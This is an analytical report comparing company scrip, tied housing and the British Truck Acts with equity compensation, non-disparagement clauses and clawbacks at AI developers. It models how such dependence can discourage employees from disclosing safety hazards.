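# Company scrip, employer-owned housing and equity pay: how dependence on an employer can suppress safety disclosure at AI developers

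## Background: scrip, company towns and equity pay

Company scrip consisted of tokens or notes that an employer issued as wages instead of money, and workers could redeem it mainly at the employer's own store. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, some American mining companies paid in scrip, owned the houses and shops, and controlled much of the local government, so a miner who lost the job could also lose the home. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) pay salaries in ordinary money, but a large part of what their staff earn comes as equity, meaning shares, options or other claims on the company's value. While a company stays private, its staff can generally sell that equity only on terms the company approves.

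The two arrangements differ greatly in the wealth and hardship of their workers, but in both the employer keeps control over something the worker needs or has already earned. That control may affect whether a worker who learns of a hazard reports it.

### Truck and scrip

Truck, an old English word for barter, meant paying wages in goods, or in credit or tokens that the worker had to spend at the employer's shop. Scrip was the token form. Miners in Ohio also received "store pay", a credit at the company's store. History Matters' *Store Pay Is Our Ruin* reprints letters from miners there, which the state's Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 1878. One, from Athens County, shows the problem with pay that only the worker could spend. A farmer came to the miner's door selling produce for thirty cents, but the miner had only a check on the company store. The farmer wanted something from the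 store and would have taken the check, but the store refused to honour it from anyone except the miner. So the farmer sold the produce to the store, and the miner bought it there for forty cents.

A correspondent from Sylvania, near Toledo, complained more about empty shelves than about prices. The store had no meat and, for most of that summer, no flour, butter or eggs, so a person on store pay bought crackers or went without. The writer reckoned that someone with cash could have saved at least 40 per cent by shopping in Toledo. These complaints are not a survey of prices, and other company stores may well have charged less. But scrip could make workers dependent on their employer without a high markup, because even at fair prices it was worth less than its face value to anyone who wanted to save it, carry it to another town or live on it after quitting. Britain banned truck through a long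 series of statutes, the Truck Acts, and the United States made payment in scrip illegal in 1938.

### Company towns

A company town was a settlement in which one employer owned most of the houses, shops and services. In the coal towns that the economist Boyd describes, the firm hired the police, collected the garbage, dispensed justice and answered, or failed to answer, residents' complaints. Gary, West Virginia, which U.S. Steel built for its coal mines, had no city government. According to *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns* (Singh, 2023), the company's general superintendent acted as mayor without standing for election and could evict residents.

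Coal companies housed their workers largely because many mines were far from any existing town. In the early 1920s the United States Coal Commission, a federal inquiry, found that 65 to 80 per cent of miners in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20 per cent in most of the Midwest, which was already settled.

The houses were tied housing, which workers could occupy only while the owner employed them. The company could usually end the leases Boyd describes on five days' notice, so a dismissed miner could lose wages and shelter within the same week. Scrip restricted how workers could use what they had already earned, while tied housing put their families' homes at risk, however much they had saved.

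### How an AI developer pays in equity

Companies grant equity to attract and keep good people, as Holloway's *Equity Compensation Basics* states, often in the form of stock options. *Startup Employee Equity Compensation*, by the lawyer Springmeyer, describes an option as a contractual right to buy shares at a set price, and the number an employee may buy typically depends on continued employment. The option becomes valuable if the shares rise far above that price. Other companies grant restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares as the employee completes the required service.

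An employee earns an equity grant over time, on a timetable called the vesting schedule. The wait before the first shares vest is called the cliff. For example, a grant of 4,000 shares might vest over four years with a one-year cliff. An employee who leaves in the eleventh month gets nothing. After twelve months, 1,000 shares become the employee's, and the rest vest in instalments over the next three years. Someone who leaves at the end of the second year keeps 2,000 shares and normally loses the other 2,000. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, abolished its cliff in December 2025, and new staff there begin to earn equity from their first day, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025).

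Vested equity can be hard to turn into cash. The holder of a vested option has to pay the set price to convert it into shares and, as Simpson points out in *A startup that goes well can be very rewarding*, has to do so before the option expires. There may then be no public market for the shares. Before Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on a stock exchange in November 2026, its ordinary shares had no public market, as it disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

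Private companies deal with this through tender offers, organised sales in which shareholders may sell some of their shares on terms the company approves. Anthropic planned one in February 2026 at a valuation of about $350 billion. Outside investors were to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock, and current and former employees with at least a year's service could sell, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. OpenAI's October 2025 offer had tighter terms, requiring staff to have held their shares for two years and capping sales at $30 million per person. *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reports that about 600 people sold a total of $6.6 billion of stock. About 75 of them reached the cap, and the other 525 sold an average of about $8.3 million each.

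OpenAI's shares resembled a currency with restricted uses, because the company decided who could sell them, when, and up to what amount. But unlike a miner paid in scrip, an employee could turn shares into $8 million, and anyone who did so depended much less on the company afterward.

A stock exchange listing gradually loosens the company's control. Staff and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) gives the schedule for the following year, in which further blocks of employees' and investors' shares can be sold at intervals. The price can change while they wait; Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50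 and closed the next day at $88.30. OpenAI, whose shares remain private, filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. At the end of October, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the expected date in 2027.

The sums are large even by technology industry standards. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received options worth an average of $1.5 million each, according to figures from the pay-data firm Equilar cited by CTech. After inflation, that is about seven times what Google's employees received before its 2004 listing. The distribution may be very uneven, and the average doesn't show how much of the equity has vested or how much an employee could sell immediately. Those two amounts matter more than the average to an employee deciding whether to speak up.

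### Promises of silence

Equity often comes with contracts, and two kinds of promise in them are easy to confuse. A non-disclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal confidential information. An engineer who signs one would break it by giving a journalist the unpublished results of a model's safety tests, even if the results are favourable to the company. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. A former employee who agreed to one would break it by writing online that the company's managers were reckless, even if the criticism relied only on a newspaper story about a safety failure there.

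The difference matters for safety because a company has ordinary reasons to want the first promise. Model designs are trade secrets, and some test results could help an attacker. It is harder to find an ordinary reason to forbid a former employee from repeating what newspapers have already printed.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in May 2024, in a passage that the software developer Willison reproduces, that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. A departing employee who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all vested equity. A term that lets a company cancel or take back pay a worker has already earned is called a clawback.

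### Who hears about a hazard

A safety disclosure is the act of telling someone about a hazard learned of at work. It has four possible audiences:

- managers, including a company's board;
- government, usually a regulator or a legislator;
- outside evaluators, the independent organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour;
- the public, whether through a journalist or in a post under the employee's own name.

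The obstacles to disclosure depend on the audience. An internal memo reveals nothing to outsiders, so neither promise need prevent it, but the manager who reads it may also influence the writer's next equity grant. An evaluator may need confidential details to judge whether a hazard is real. The non-disclosure agreement may cover those details, and the employee may not know how much the company has agreed to share. A public warning can break both promises. Reports to government often have legal protection that a private contract cannot remove, though this protection varies widely by place and type of hazard.

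### Exit, voice and the claim

The economist Albert Hirschman provided the standard terms for this kind of choice in 1970. People who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to improve it by complaining, which he called voice. Voice includes speaking privately to a manager as well as appealing to an outside authority or the public, so it covers all four audiences. A complaint carries more weight from someone who could plausibly resign. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

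Employees can also resign first and speak afterwards. This is an obvious course for someone with a warning about an AI developer, since the company cannot dismiss a person who has already left. A lifelong non-disparagement clause backed by a clawback would block this course.

This report tests whether an employer that controls what workers need, or what they have already earned, can make it harder for them both to leave and to speak up. Housing tied to a job is the clearest example of control over a need. Scrip gives the employer control over earnings. On this argument, so does vested equity that the company can cancel or that the worker cannot sell without its consent. Unvested equity does not fit neatly into either category, because workers have not yet earned it but have often turned down other jobs and stayed for years expecting to receive it.

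The comparison between company stock and scrip is an argument from analogy, with no recognised author or supporting body of scholarship. It could fail by misdescribing either scrip or company stock.

Miners may have been less trapped than scrip and tied housing suggest. The economic historian Price Fishback, whose work Boyd summarises, concluded that coal miners protected themselves through both "voice and exit", by striking and joining unions and by quitting and moving to better mines. According to Singh, the economist William Boal likewise found that miners in West Virginia changed employers fairly quickly when wages differed, partly because the railway that carried the coal out also ran passenger cars. Boyd's own comparison of food prices and incomes gives less support to this view. Real incomes, adjusted for food prices alone, were about 70 per cent higher in a district like Illinois,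 where few miners lived in company towns, which Boyd takes as a sign that miners moved easily within a district but not between districts. If ordinary miners could leave and complain despite tied housing and scrip, the historical side of the analogy supports a much weaker conclusion than it seems to.

The comparison with company towns is weaker at AI developers because researchers there can be very well paid. A researcher with savings and several competing offers can give up a very large sum, and may do so with little fear for the rent. Such a researcher does not depend on the employer for the next meal, as the miner did. The researcher could still lose a great deal of money, but the size of the sum alone does not show whether the prospect of losing it keeps well-paid people quiet.

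Equity may give an employer power over workers for longer than the company town did. A miner who had moved away, spent his remaining scrip and found work elsewhere had nothing left for the old employer to take. A former employee of a private AI developer may hold vested shares for years after leaving, and may need the company's approval to sell them in the next tender offer.

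## How dependence enters a worker's decision to speak

A worker who reports a hazard may lose a job, a home, future pay or past pay, and the employer's hold over each of these is different. A small model helps to keep them apart. For someone still in the job, the expected loss from speaking is:

p(J + U + H) + qV + A

- p is the chance that the employer dismisses the worker for speaking.
- J is the pay the worker loses while out of work.
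- U is the worker's unvested equity.
- H is the cost of losing housing, or anything else tied to the job.
- q is the chance that the company cancels pay the worker has already earned, or makes it unsaleable.
- V is the value of that earned pay.
- A is the legal cost.

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance, so a one-in-four chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $25. The chances p and q depend on whom the worker tells. Telling a regulator who keeps the worker's name secret may bring both close to zero, while publishing a signed newspaper article raises them.

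The exit cost is J + U + H, all of which a worker loses by resigning, even without complaining. The speech cost is what the worker can expect to lose by speaking. For an employee, it is the whole expression above. For someone who has already left, it is only qV + A, because they no longer have a job to lose.

### A miner and a researcher

Both of the following examples are invented, and their figures are not estimates of anything.

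A miner rents a company house and takes part of his wages in scrip. If he complains about gas in the mine, he has an even chance of being dismissed. Finding another job would take four weeks, and losing the house would cost him the equivalent of eight weeks' pay. The company also owes him two weeks' pay, some of it in scrip, and there is an even chance it would refuse to honour the debt.

A researcher at a private AI developer wants to warn the public about a model. The chance of dismissal is 30 per cent. Dismissal would cost $150,000 in salary and $2 million in unvested equity. The researcher also holds $3 million of vested equity, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the company would cancel it or block its sale. Lawyers would cost $50,000.

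| | Miner (weeks of pay) | Researcher ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dismissal, p | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pay lost while out of work, J | 4 | 0.15 |
| Unvested equity, U | 0 | 2 |
| Housing, H | 8 | 0 |
| Chance of losing earned pay, q | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Earned pay at risk, V | 2 | 3 |
| Legal cost, A | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Exit cost** | 12 | 2.15 |
| **Speech cost while employed** | 7 | 0.995 |
| **Speech cost after leaving** | 1 | 0.35 |

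The house accounts for four of the miner's seven weeks, and unvested equity accounts for $600,000 of the researcher's $995,000. The miner would lose the house, and the researcher the equity, only by losing the job. The totals don't show which worker is under more pressure, because the model counts every dollar the same regardless of how much the worker has saved.

After leaving the company, the researcher still has a speech cost of $350,000 if there is a clawback. Without one, the cost is $50,000, all of it for lawyers. The clawback therefore makes up about six-sevenths of the speech cost for the researcher who has left, compared with less than a third for the one who is still employed. The miner's speech cost falls to one week's pay after he leaves, and to nothing once the company has settled what it owes him.

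Once a mining company had evicted a family, it could no longer threaten them with the loss of their house. The threat of a clawback, however, continues after an employee leaves, until they sell the shares or the company gives up the right to cancel them.

Resigning in order to speak is expensive in both examples. The researcher would lose the exit cost of $2.15 million for certain and then face the remaining $350,000, a total of $2.5 million. Speaking from inside the company has an expected cost of less than half that, because the company may never dismiss the researcher. Speaking costs least for people who have already left for some other reason, and a clawback affects these people most.

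### The blacklist

Employers had an older way to punish people who had left: the blacklist, a shared list of workers whom they agreed not to hire. After a worker leaves, a blacklist adds to his speech cost the pay he loses when other firms turn him away. Suppose that the miner, now settled in another district, has a one-in-four chance of being blacklisted if he speaks, and that this would cost him 20 weeks' pay. His expected loss is five weeks' pay, not far short of the seven weeks' pay he stood to lose when he lived in the company's house.

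Martin Irons led a strike in 1886 against the railroads that the financier Jay Gould controlled in the American Southwest. Pearson (2023), in *The 1886 Southwest Railroad Strike, J. West Goodwin's Law and Order League*, reports that hiring managers afterward repeatedly refused him work as a machinist or boilermaker. He changed his name and wore disguises, but people usually recognised him, and for a time he sold peanuts in St. Louis. He died in Texas in 1900 with almost no money. Pearson argues that such punishments also frightened the workers who had kept their jobs. By the early 1910s, 23 states had banned blacklists, but many employers kept using them, and workers could seldom prove who had passed on their names.

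Irons was a strike leader, so his case is weak evidence about people who report hazards. Employers also blacklisted workers for many ordinary reasons. On the Burlington railroad, strike activity ranked ninth among 28 reasons, which included drunkenness and theft.

A British case is closer to safety disclosure. Large construction companies sent the names of workers they considered unsuitable to a body called the Consulting Association, and checked job applicants against its secret list. *Blacklisting in Employment*, a 2013 report by the Scottish Affairs Committee, described how the workers got no explanation and had no right of appeal. The data protection regulator seized about 3,200 cards on individuals, and Davidson quoted some of them in an annex to that report. One card recorded that a worker "showed signs of militancy over safety", and another that a worker had raised health and safety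 issues with the site manager. The second worker had gone only to a manager, the least public audience possible. These extracts come from a fraction of the files and cannot show how common such entries were, but the committee stated in a later report that workers had often lost jobs this way for pursuing union and safety issues.

A blacklist works only if other employers cooperate, and it hurts only people who still need work in the same trade. A company can enforce a clawback by itself, even against someone who has retired. The clawback also serves the company better as a warning because it is in writing. The construction workers may have suspected that a blacklist existed, but a secret list can't deter people who have never heard of it.

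### High pay and dependence

Salary does not appear in the model. A high salary raises J by making each month out of work more expensive, but J also depends on how long the worker is out of work and what the next job pays. Economists use the term "employment rent" for the gap between the value of a job and the value of the worker's next best option. CORE Econ's *Unit 6 The firm and its employees*, an economics textbook chapter, gives the example of a well-paid accountant whose employment rent is low because accountants are scarce and another firm would soon offer a similar salary. A job that comes with housing and medical insurance has a high employment rent, because the worker would lose those too.

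An AI researcher with several job offers resembles the accountant. If the hypothetical researcher had the same salary but no unvested equity and no clawback, the cost of speaking up while employed would fall from $995,000 to $95,000.

High pay creates dependence when it exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call this an efficiency wage, and *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) sets out a standard version of the theory. In the model, firms cannot watch every worker all the time. Dismissal would not deter slacking if workers could immediately find equally good jobs, so a firm pays more than the going wage to make the job worth keeping. A worker will make the effort if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from dismissal, is at least as large as the gain from slacking. If slacking is worth $1,000 a month to a worker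 and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent a month, the job has to be worth at least $10,000 more than unemployment. When every firm raises its wages, none pays above the going rate. But firms hire fewer people at those wages, and the prospect of a long search for work then deters slacking.

The same reasoning applies to speaking, with two differences. An employer can miss slacking but will notice a public warning. Workers also gain personally from slacking but may gain very little from reporting a hazard, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter a report.

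Efficiency wages probably explain only a small part of what AI developers pay. Shapiro and Stiglitz expected their theory to matter most in lower-paid, lower-skilled, blue-collar work, and companies competing for a few hundred sought-after researchers would have to pay a great deal even if they could watch them constantly. The stigma of dismissal is more relevant here. Shapiro and Stiglitz left it out by assuming that all workers were identical, but they acknowledged that it could discipline workers even when jobs were plentiful. If rival AI developers were wary of hiring anyone who had criticised an employer in public, J could be large, even without a blacklist, for a researcher whom they would otherwise compete to hire.

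For people with fewer options, J can be much larger than the wages they miss between jobs. CORE Econ cites a study of experienced workers who lost their jobs in mass lay-offs in Pennsylvania in 1982, when work there was hard to find. Over the next five years they lost the equivalent of a full year's earnings, partly because their new jobs paid less. If the miner's J were 52 weeks instead of four, his speech cost would rise from seven weeks to 31.

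Deferred pay is another source of dependence. The worker earns less now in return for more later, and loses the later pay if they leave or are dismissed. Balan, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, summarises Edward Lazear's 1979 theory that firms underpay younger workers and overpay older ones where supervision is costly, which gives both groups a reason to behave well and stay. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, call what the worker would forfeit on dismissal a trust fund, a description that closely fits unvested equity.

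There is good evidence that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examines 723 firms that suddenly dropped the vesting periods on their stock options after a change in accounting rules, which let chief executives keep 33 per cent more of their options if they left. The share of chief executives leaving voluntarily then rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The study covers only chief executives and does not measure whether they spoke up.

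Deferred pay also gives the employer a motive to dismiss people. Shapiro and Stiglitz compare it to a bond that the worker posts and the firm holds. The firm could keep the bond by accusing the worker of slacking, and outsiders would find it hard to judge who was right. In the example, dismissing the researcher would save the company $2 million in stock, and a dispute over safety might provide the excuse. Doing this often would hurt the firm's reputation, but Shapiro and Stiglitz doubt that this is a reliable check, because job applicants rarely know why earlier workers were dismissed.

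Competition between employers can make unvested equity less of a deterrent to speaking. If a rival offered the researcher $1.5 million in new stock to replace what they would forfeit if dismissed, the cost of speaking while employed would drop from $995,000 to $545,000. The $350,000 cost that remains after leaving would not change, because a new employer's offer would not protect shares in the old one.

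### What the model leaves out

The model includes the costs of speaking but no reason to speak. A purely selfish worker seldom has one, because the benefit of a disclosure goes mostly to other people. Suppose a researcher's warning prevents $100 million of damage that would have fallen evenly on a million people, including the researcher. The researcher's share of the benefit is $100. Even without a clawback, a selfish researcher would not spend $50,000 on lawyers to gain $100.

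People who speak up must therefore care about something besides their own money. The model can represent conscience as the amount a person would give up to get a warning out. A former researcher willing to give up $200,000 would speak if the cost were $50,000 but stay silent if it were $350,000. One willing to give up $1 million would speak in either case, and one willing to give up only $10,000 would speak in neither. A clawback that raises the cost from $50,000 to $350,000 therefore changes the behaviour of people whose limits fall between those amounts, but the model does not determine how many such people there are.

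Conscience is a weaker motive for speaking up when workers believe that doing so will change nothing. Someone who would give up $400,000 for a warning that was sure to succeed might give up only $40,000 for one with a 10 per cent chance of success. A company could therefore silence people without threatening them, by ignoring every complaint.

The role of loyalty is less clear. CORE Econ lists gratitude to an employer and a sense of responsibility towards colleagues among the reasons people work hard. The same feelings could lead an employee to raise a problem with managers early but also to keep it from the newspapers. An employee may also sincerely believe that the company is more careful than its rivals and that a scandal would help the less careful ones. That person's silence might look exactly like silence caused by fear of losing equity.

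Equity can also discourage disclosure without any threat from the company. If a warning cut the share price by 10 per cent, the researcher's $3 million of vested stock would lose $300,000, the same as the expected loss from the clawback. Removing the clawback would leave that loss in place, because it comes from owning a stake in the company, which scrip did not give miners.

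## Payment in tokens and the Truck Acts

Miners depended on scrip out of need, and in Britain that need often began with a long wait for wages. A miner who had worked for a week and had to wait another to be paid still had to eat, and his employer set the terms for getting some of the money early.

### Waiting for wages

Parliament ordered an inquiry into truck in 1870. *General Description of the Truck System* (Bowen and Sellar, 1871) describes what the commissioners found in the coal and iron districts of Scotland. Employers in Lanarkshire and Ayrshire paid every fortnight or every month, and a worker who ran short before payday could ask the company's office for an advance. Some companies charged a fee called poundage, commonly between sixpence and a shilling in the pound, or 2.5 to 5 per cent for a loan of a few weeks at most. Others made advances only if the worker spent most of the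 money at the company's store. In England such a store was called a tommy shop, "tommy" being slang for provisions.

The advance might come as cash or as a "line", a written order for goods at the store. Workers resold their lines for drink, and at one works people did a considerable trade in buying them below face value.

Workers who took cash and spent it elsewhere were called slopers. At Carnbroe, in Lanarkshire, the cash office stood 50 to 70 yards from the store and sent it slips showing who had received an advance and how much. A clerk compared the slips with the store's books and listed the slopers. The storekeeper, Gavin Whitelaw, then marked the worst cases with a cross, and those men got no more advances. Whitelaw told the inquiry that he tried to get back about three-quarters of the money but never managed it.

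He also urged men to ask for advances more often. A few years earlier, when trade was slack, he and the oversman, or foreman, had chosen to dismiss men who did not usually take advances. A miner whose savings let him avoid the store could therefore lose his job for doing so.

William Dodds, who worked at Carphin, lost a son in May 1870. His workmates subscribed 24 shillings, which the company was to advance against their next pay, but the clerk gave Dodds only half in cash and the rest as credit at the store. About a fortnight later a second son died. The men raised 21s. 6d., and the clerk offered six shillings in cash and fifteen in store credit. Dodds explained that he needed the money to bury his child, but the clerk refused, so he paid for the funeral with money he had set aside for his grocer. He owed the store nothing, and the company was holding a fortnight of his wages. The clerk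 largely confirmed the story. Employers regarded such advances as a favour, because the wages were not yet due.

An employee of a private AI developer draws a salary while waiting for a tender offer, and does not have to borrow from the company to buy food.

Witnesses disagreed about the stores' prices. Ralph Moore, a government inspector of mines, thought they were often lower than those of the small shops nearby, and two other officials thought the prices were about the same. Bowen and Sellar gave more weight to strong evidence of habitually high prices. Some of the overcharging was petty. One customer complained that the store charged 3½d. instead of 3¼d. for half of an item priced at 6½d., about 8 per cent too much.

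### Why employers used truck, and why Parliament banned it

The simplest explanation is that truck was a hidden cut in wages. Bowen and Sellar described how little a company risked by running a store. It could buy goods on two months' credit and collect the price from its workers' wages before the bill fell due, and it had few bad debts and set its own prices. If workers had been able to bargain freely, employers with stores should have had to offer higher wages to compensate. The commissioners found no apparent difference in wages between districts with and without stores, which suggests that the workers bore the cost, although this was an impression and not a careful comparison.

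The stores also had drawbacks for employers. The manager of the Drumpellier collieries had difficulty hiring good men because of the store there, and the works' proprietor admitted that the best men never went into the store.

Some employers may have used truck because they were short of coin. Hansard's report of 17 March 1830 includes a description of weavers who occasionally persuaded their employers to pay them a shilling or 1s. 6d. in money. One sovereign, a gold coin worth twenty shillings, could pay twelve to twenty of them. The writer blamed truck for driving coin out of circulation, but the same facts fit a shortage, since an employer who had gold and no small change would have found it hard to pay such wages any other way. A shortage cannot explain Carnbroe, where the company handed out cash and then tried to recover it 70 yards away.

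The state also had an interest in truck. Tan (2011), in *Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent‐seeking state in Britain*, treats scrip as a private currency that competed with the official one. Scrip made up 38 per cent of all wages in some areas. Between about 1850 and 1875, the total value of coal companies' scrip in circulation was still at least 9 to 24 per cent of that of the banknotes issued by English country banks or by Scottish banks. A government earns a profit, called seigniorage, from issuing money, and loses some of it when people use something else. Tan argues that protecting this profit was part of the motive for the 1831 ban.

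The figure of 38 per cent applies only to some areas, and the national share may have been much lower. Tan's argument explains why the state suppressed scrip, while the other two explain why employers issued it, so all three could be correct. Some employers and shopkeepers also wanted a ban for commercial reasons. Hansard for 1 March 1830 records Staffordshire petitions against truck from the Chamber of Commerce of the Potteries and from shopkeepers. Employers who paid in cash had to compete with those who did not, and shopkeepers lost customers to the company store. The Chamber's petition also described the harm to workers, who had to take goods at the master's price and often resold them at a loss to pay the rent.

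### The Act of 1831

Earlier laws had dealt with truck one trade at a time. The Truck Act of 1831 replaced them with a single law for a longer list of trades. Its third section, which the House of Lords quoted in *Williams and Others v. North's Navigation Collieries, Ltd* (1906), required employers in those trades to pay "the entire amount of the wages" in coin, and made payment in goods "illegal, null and void". The Act also voided contracts for payment in goods and contracts that dictated where workers should spend their wages. The text in Redgrave and Scrivener's 1895 manual of factory law counts any "understanding, device, contrivance, collusion, or arrangement" about wages as a contract, whether written or oral. Employers could still deduct the cost of certain things they supplied, including rent, fuel and medicine, if the worker had signed an agreement.

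Truck continued after this Act, contrary to common belief. Hansard's report of 12 September 1831 shows that one member of Parliament predicted this while the bill was under debate. He warned that a manufacturer could pay his men in money at one counter and then force them to spend it at another by threatening to dismiss them. Carnbroe's two offices worked in almost exactly this way.

Forty years after the Act, the president of the Miners' National Association estimated that about 25,000 Scottish miners and ironworkers were at works with a store or poundage, and about 20,000 at works with no store. A union leader had reason to overestimate the first number, which also includes workers at places that charged poundage but sold nothing. Even so, the commissioners found many stores operating openly. In the east of Scotland, according to Moore, the stores began to close in about 1831 and gradually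 disappeared. Employers there paid every week or fortnight and generally charged no poundage. But the Act also applied in the west, so it cannot fully explain the difference between east and west.

The Act was weak partly because nobody had the job of enforcing it. Dykes, the public prosecutor for the Hamilton district of Lanarkshire, told the commissioners that he would not act even if a miner complained to him. The miner would have to hire a lawyer at his own expense and bring the case in his own name. Dykes could not remember any other Act of Parliament in the same condition. Many people in Scotland also believed, apparently because of a court decision, that an employer did not break the law if his only threat was to stop future advances.

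In the middle of the century, local anti-truck societies raised money to take employers to court, doing some of the work that public prosecutors declined. They could pay a miner's lawyer but not protect his job, and the best witness against an employer was usually someone the employer could dismiss. Cameron, a journalist on the *North British Daily Mail* who investigated the stores, found that miners greatly disliked giving information that might displease their employers. He thought expense kept them from suing for their wages and fear of dismissal kept them from bringing criminal complaints.

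A worker who rented a company house was in a worse position. At Jerviston, another Lanarkshire works, men had to rent from the company as well as use its store. The underground manager there told a collier named Howieson and his grown-up sons, who lived together, that every young man had to take his own house because some of the company's houses were empty. Cameron observed that married men suffered most from the stores, because they usually rented from the employer and could not easily move their families.

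### Shetland: selling fish to the landlord

In the Shetland Islands, off the north coast of Scotland, where most men both farmed and fished, control of land gave power over workers. Sheriff William Guthrie opened hearings in Lerwick on New Year's Day 1872 and asked about 17,000 questions, according to Shetland Museum and Archives' *The New Year, 1872 and the Truck Commission*. Guthrie's *Second Shetland Truck System Report* (1872) confirmed that tenants on a number of estates had to deliver their fish to the landlord, or to a merchant who leased the estate, to keep their farms. Tenants on other estates were nominally free to sell to anyone.

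At Quendale, where about 50 fishermen worked, the landlord had gathered his tenants in the schoolroom and read out a rule that they must give him "every tail of their fish" for as long as they held their land. He would evict anyone who did not. A landlord could remove a tenant with forty days' notice, and another farm was hard to find. Guthrie found that threats of eviction, and fines known as liberty money, were uncommon but frequent enough to prevent widespread disobedience.

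Shetland fishermen waited far longer for payment than workers in Lanarkshire. The main fishing season ended in about mid-August, but the merchant did not settle the price until some time between November and January. Until then the fisherman's family lived partly on credit at the merchant's shop. Other shopkeepers were reluctant to lend because they knew the merchant would deduct his own bill and the rent before the fisherman received anything, so Shetland merchants did not need a list of slopers.

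John Halcrow's case shows another danger of waiting. At the 1870 settlement, Robert Mouat, a merchant who leased an estate in Sandwick parish, told Halcrow he had no money and gave him a receipt for the next year's rent instead. Mouat then went bankrupt, and Halcrow had to pay the rent again.

One landlord, John Bruce, whose family owned the Sumburgh estate, said in his defence that he paid his tenants the full market price for their fish and provided good fishing stations. He thought that many fishermen could not manage their own affairs and had to be "generally treated like children". Witnesses agreed that he never refused his tenants cash advances, up to the full value of the fish they had delivered. Yet his tenants complained about their "bondage" more loudly than any others. Some of their complaints were about prices at his shop, but they also wanted the freedom to dry and sell their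 own fish, which cash advances did not give them.

Merchants could also be under pressure. One of them, Sandison, said that in about 1860 landlords' agents on the island of Unst had demanded that he advance the fishermen's rent. If he refused, they would send the men to fish for someone else. He went on lending until he saw that he was, in his words, "advancing to my own ruin". By 1872 his own firm held the lease on a large part of the island. The lease did not oblige the tenants to sell their fish to the firm, and Sandison had told them so. But the firm could evict anyone who broke its farming rules, and could deny all the tenants the peat they burned for fuel. Sandison said the firm had never used either power. Most of the tenants sold to the firm anyway, and Guthrie concluded that they could hardly do otherwise. Unst also had few other large buyers, so it is impossible to tell how much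 of the firm's trade depended on the tenants' fear.

### Who was willing to testify

Guthrie reported that the fishermen's complaints "were not loud or frequent". He put this down to generations of submission, but the fishermen could also have been fairly content. Some told him that the system was a natural one.

The evidence about Mouat supports the view that fear kept tenants quiet. He had lost his lease about two years before the hearings, and several of his former tenants came forward to describe how he had treated them. They spoke with "an earnestness of hatred" that Guthrie heard from no one about a merchant still in the islands. In terms of the model set out earlier, speaking now carried almost no penalty for them. But Mouat was probably also a worse master than most, especially as his business failed, so his tenants had more to complain about.

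Other witnesses fit this pattern less easily. The only fishermen who volunteered grievances to Guthrie were those whose landlords could evict them for selling their fish elsewhere. They had the most to lose, but also the strongest complaint. In the mining districts, Bowen and Sellar remarked on the "absence of reticence" among Scottish workers, many of whom testified in detail about their employers. Some had already suffered reprisals. John Stark told the inquiry that Jerviston had dismissed him, partly for not using the store and partly for not renting a house.

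In 1883 the Napier Commission, an inquiry into the condition of small tenant farmers, came to Shetland. A minister from the island of Fetlar testified that he had called a meeting and urged his parishioners to give evidence, but none would. In the Napier Commission's *Raefirth, Mid Yell, 14 July 1883*, he explained that perhaps they did not like to come, and that they "would have a feeling in speaking in regard to the proprietor". Elsewhere in the islands people had grown bolder, and some witnesses that year were quite combative, according to Shetland Museum and Archives, which notes that the herring industry had by then changed the way many of the men earned their living.

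### The later Acts and their repeal

The 1831 Act did not protect Shetland's fishermen, because their trade was not listed and, in any case, they were paid a price for their fish rather than a wage. According to Hansard for 19 July 1872, the Home Secretary told the Commons that the government's new truck bill would not help them either.

Parliament strengthened the law in 1887 with the Truck Amendment Act, which dropped the list of trades and covered manual workers generally, apart from domestic servants. It banned poundage on advances that workers were entitled to receive. Employers could no longer dismiss a worker because of where he spent his wages. Inspectors of factories and mines became responsible for enforcement, so a case no longer depended on a miner being able to afford a lawyer. Magistrates could not hear a case against an employer in their own trade.

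A speaker in the Irish Senate said that most employers were paying in money by this time (Oireachtas, 1991). The new Act extended to people who knitted at home and sold their work to shopkeepers, but shopkeepers in Shetland went on paying knitters in goods until the Second World War.

Employers also took back wages through fines. In 1888 the Home Secretary told the Commons that the Truck Acts did not mention fines for negligence or misconduct, so an employer could deduct them if the worker's contract provided for it (Hansard, 12 November 1888). The Truck Act of 1896 allowed fines only under terms that the employer had posted or the worker had signed, and required the fines to be fair and reasonable. Within months an MP, Samuel Woods, complained that several large railway companies had responded by posting long lists of new fines (Hansard, 23 February 1897). The Home Secretary later admitted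 that the inspectors had no power over the railways, but maintained that the Act could still work because a railwayman could ask his employer for a copy of the terms (Hansard, 9 August 1898). Enforcement again depended on a worker confronting his employer.

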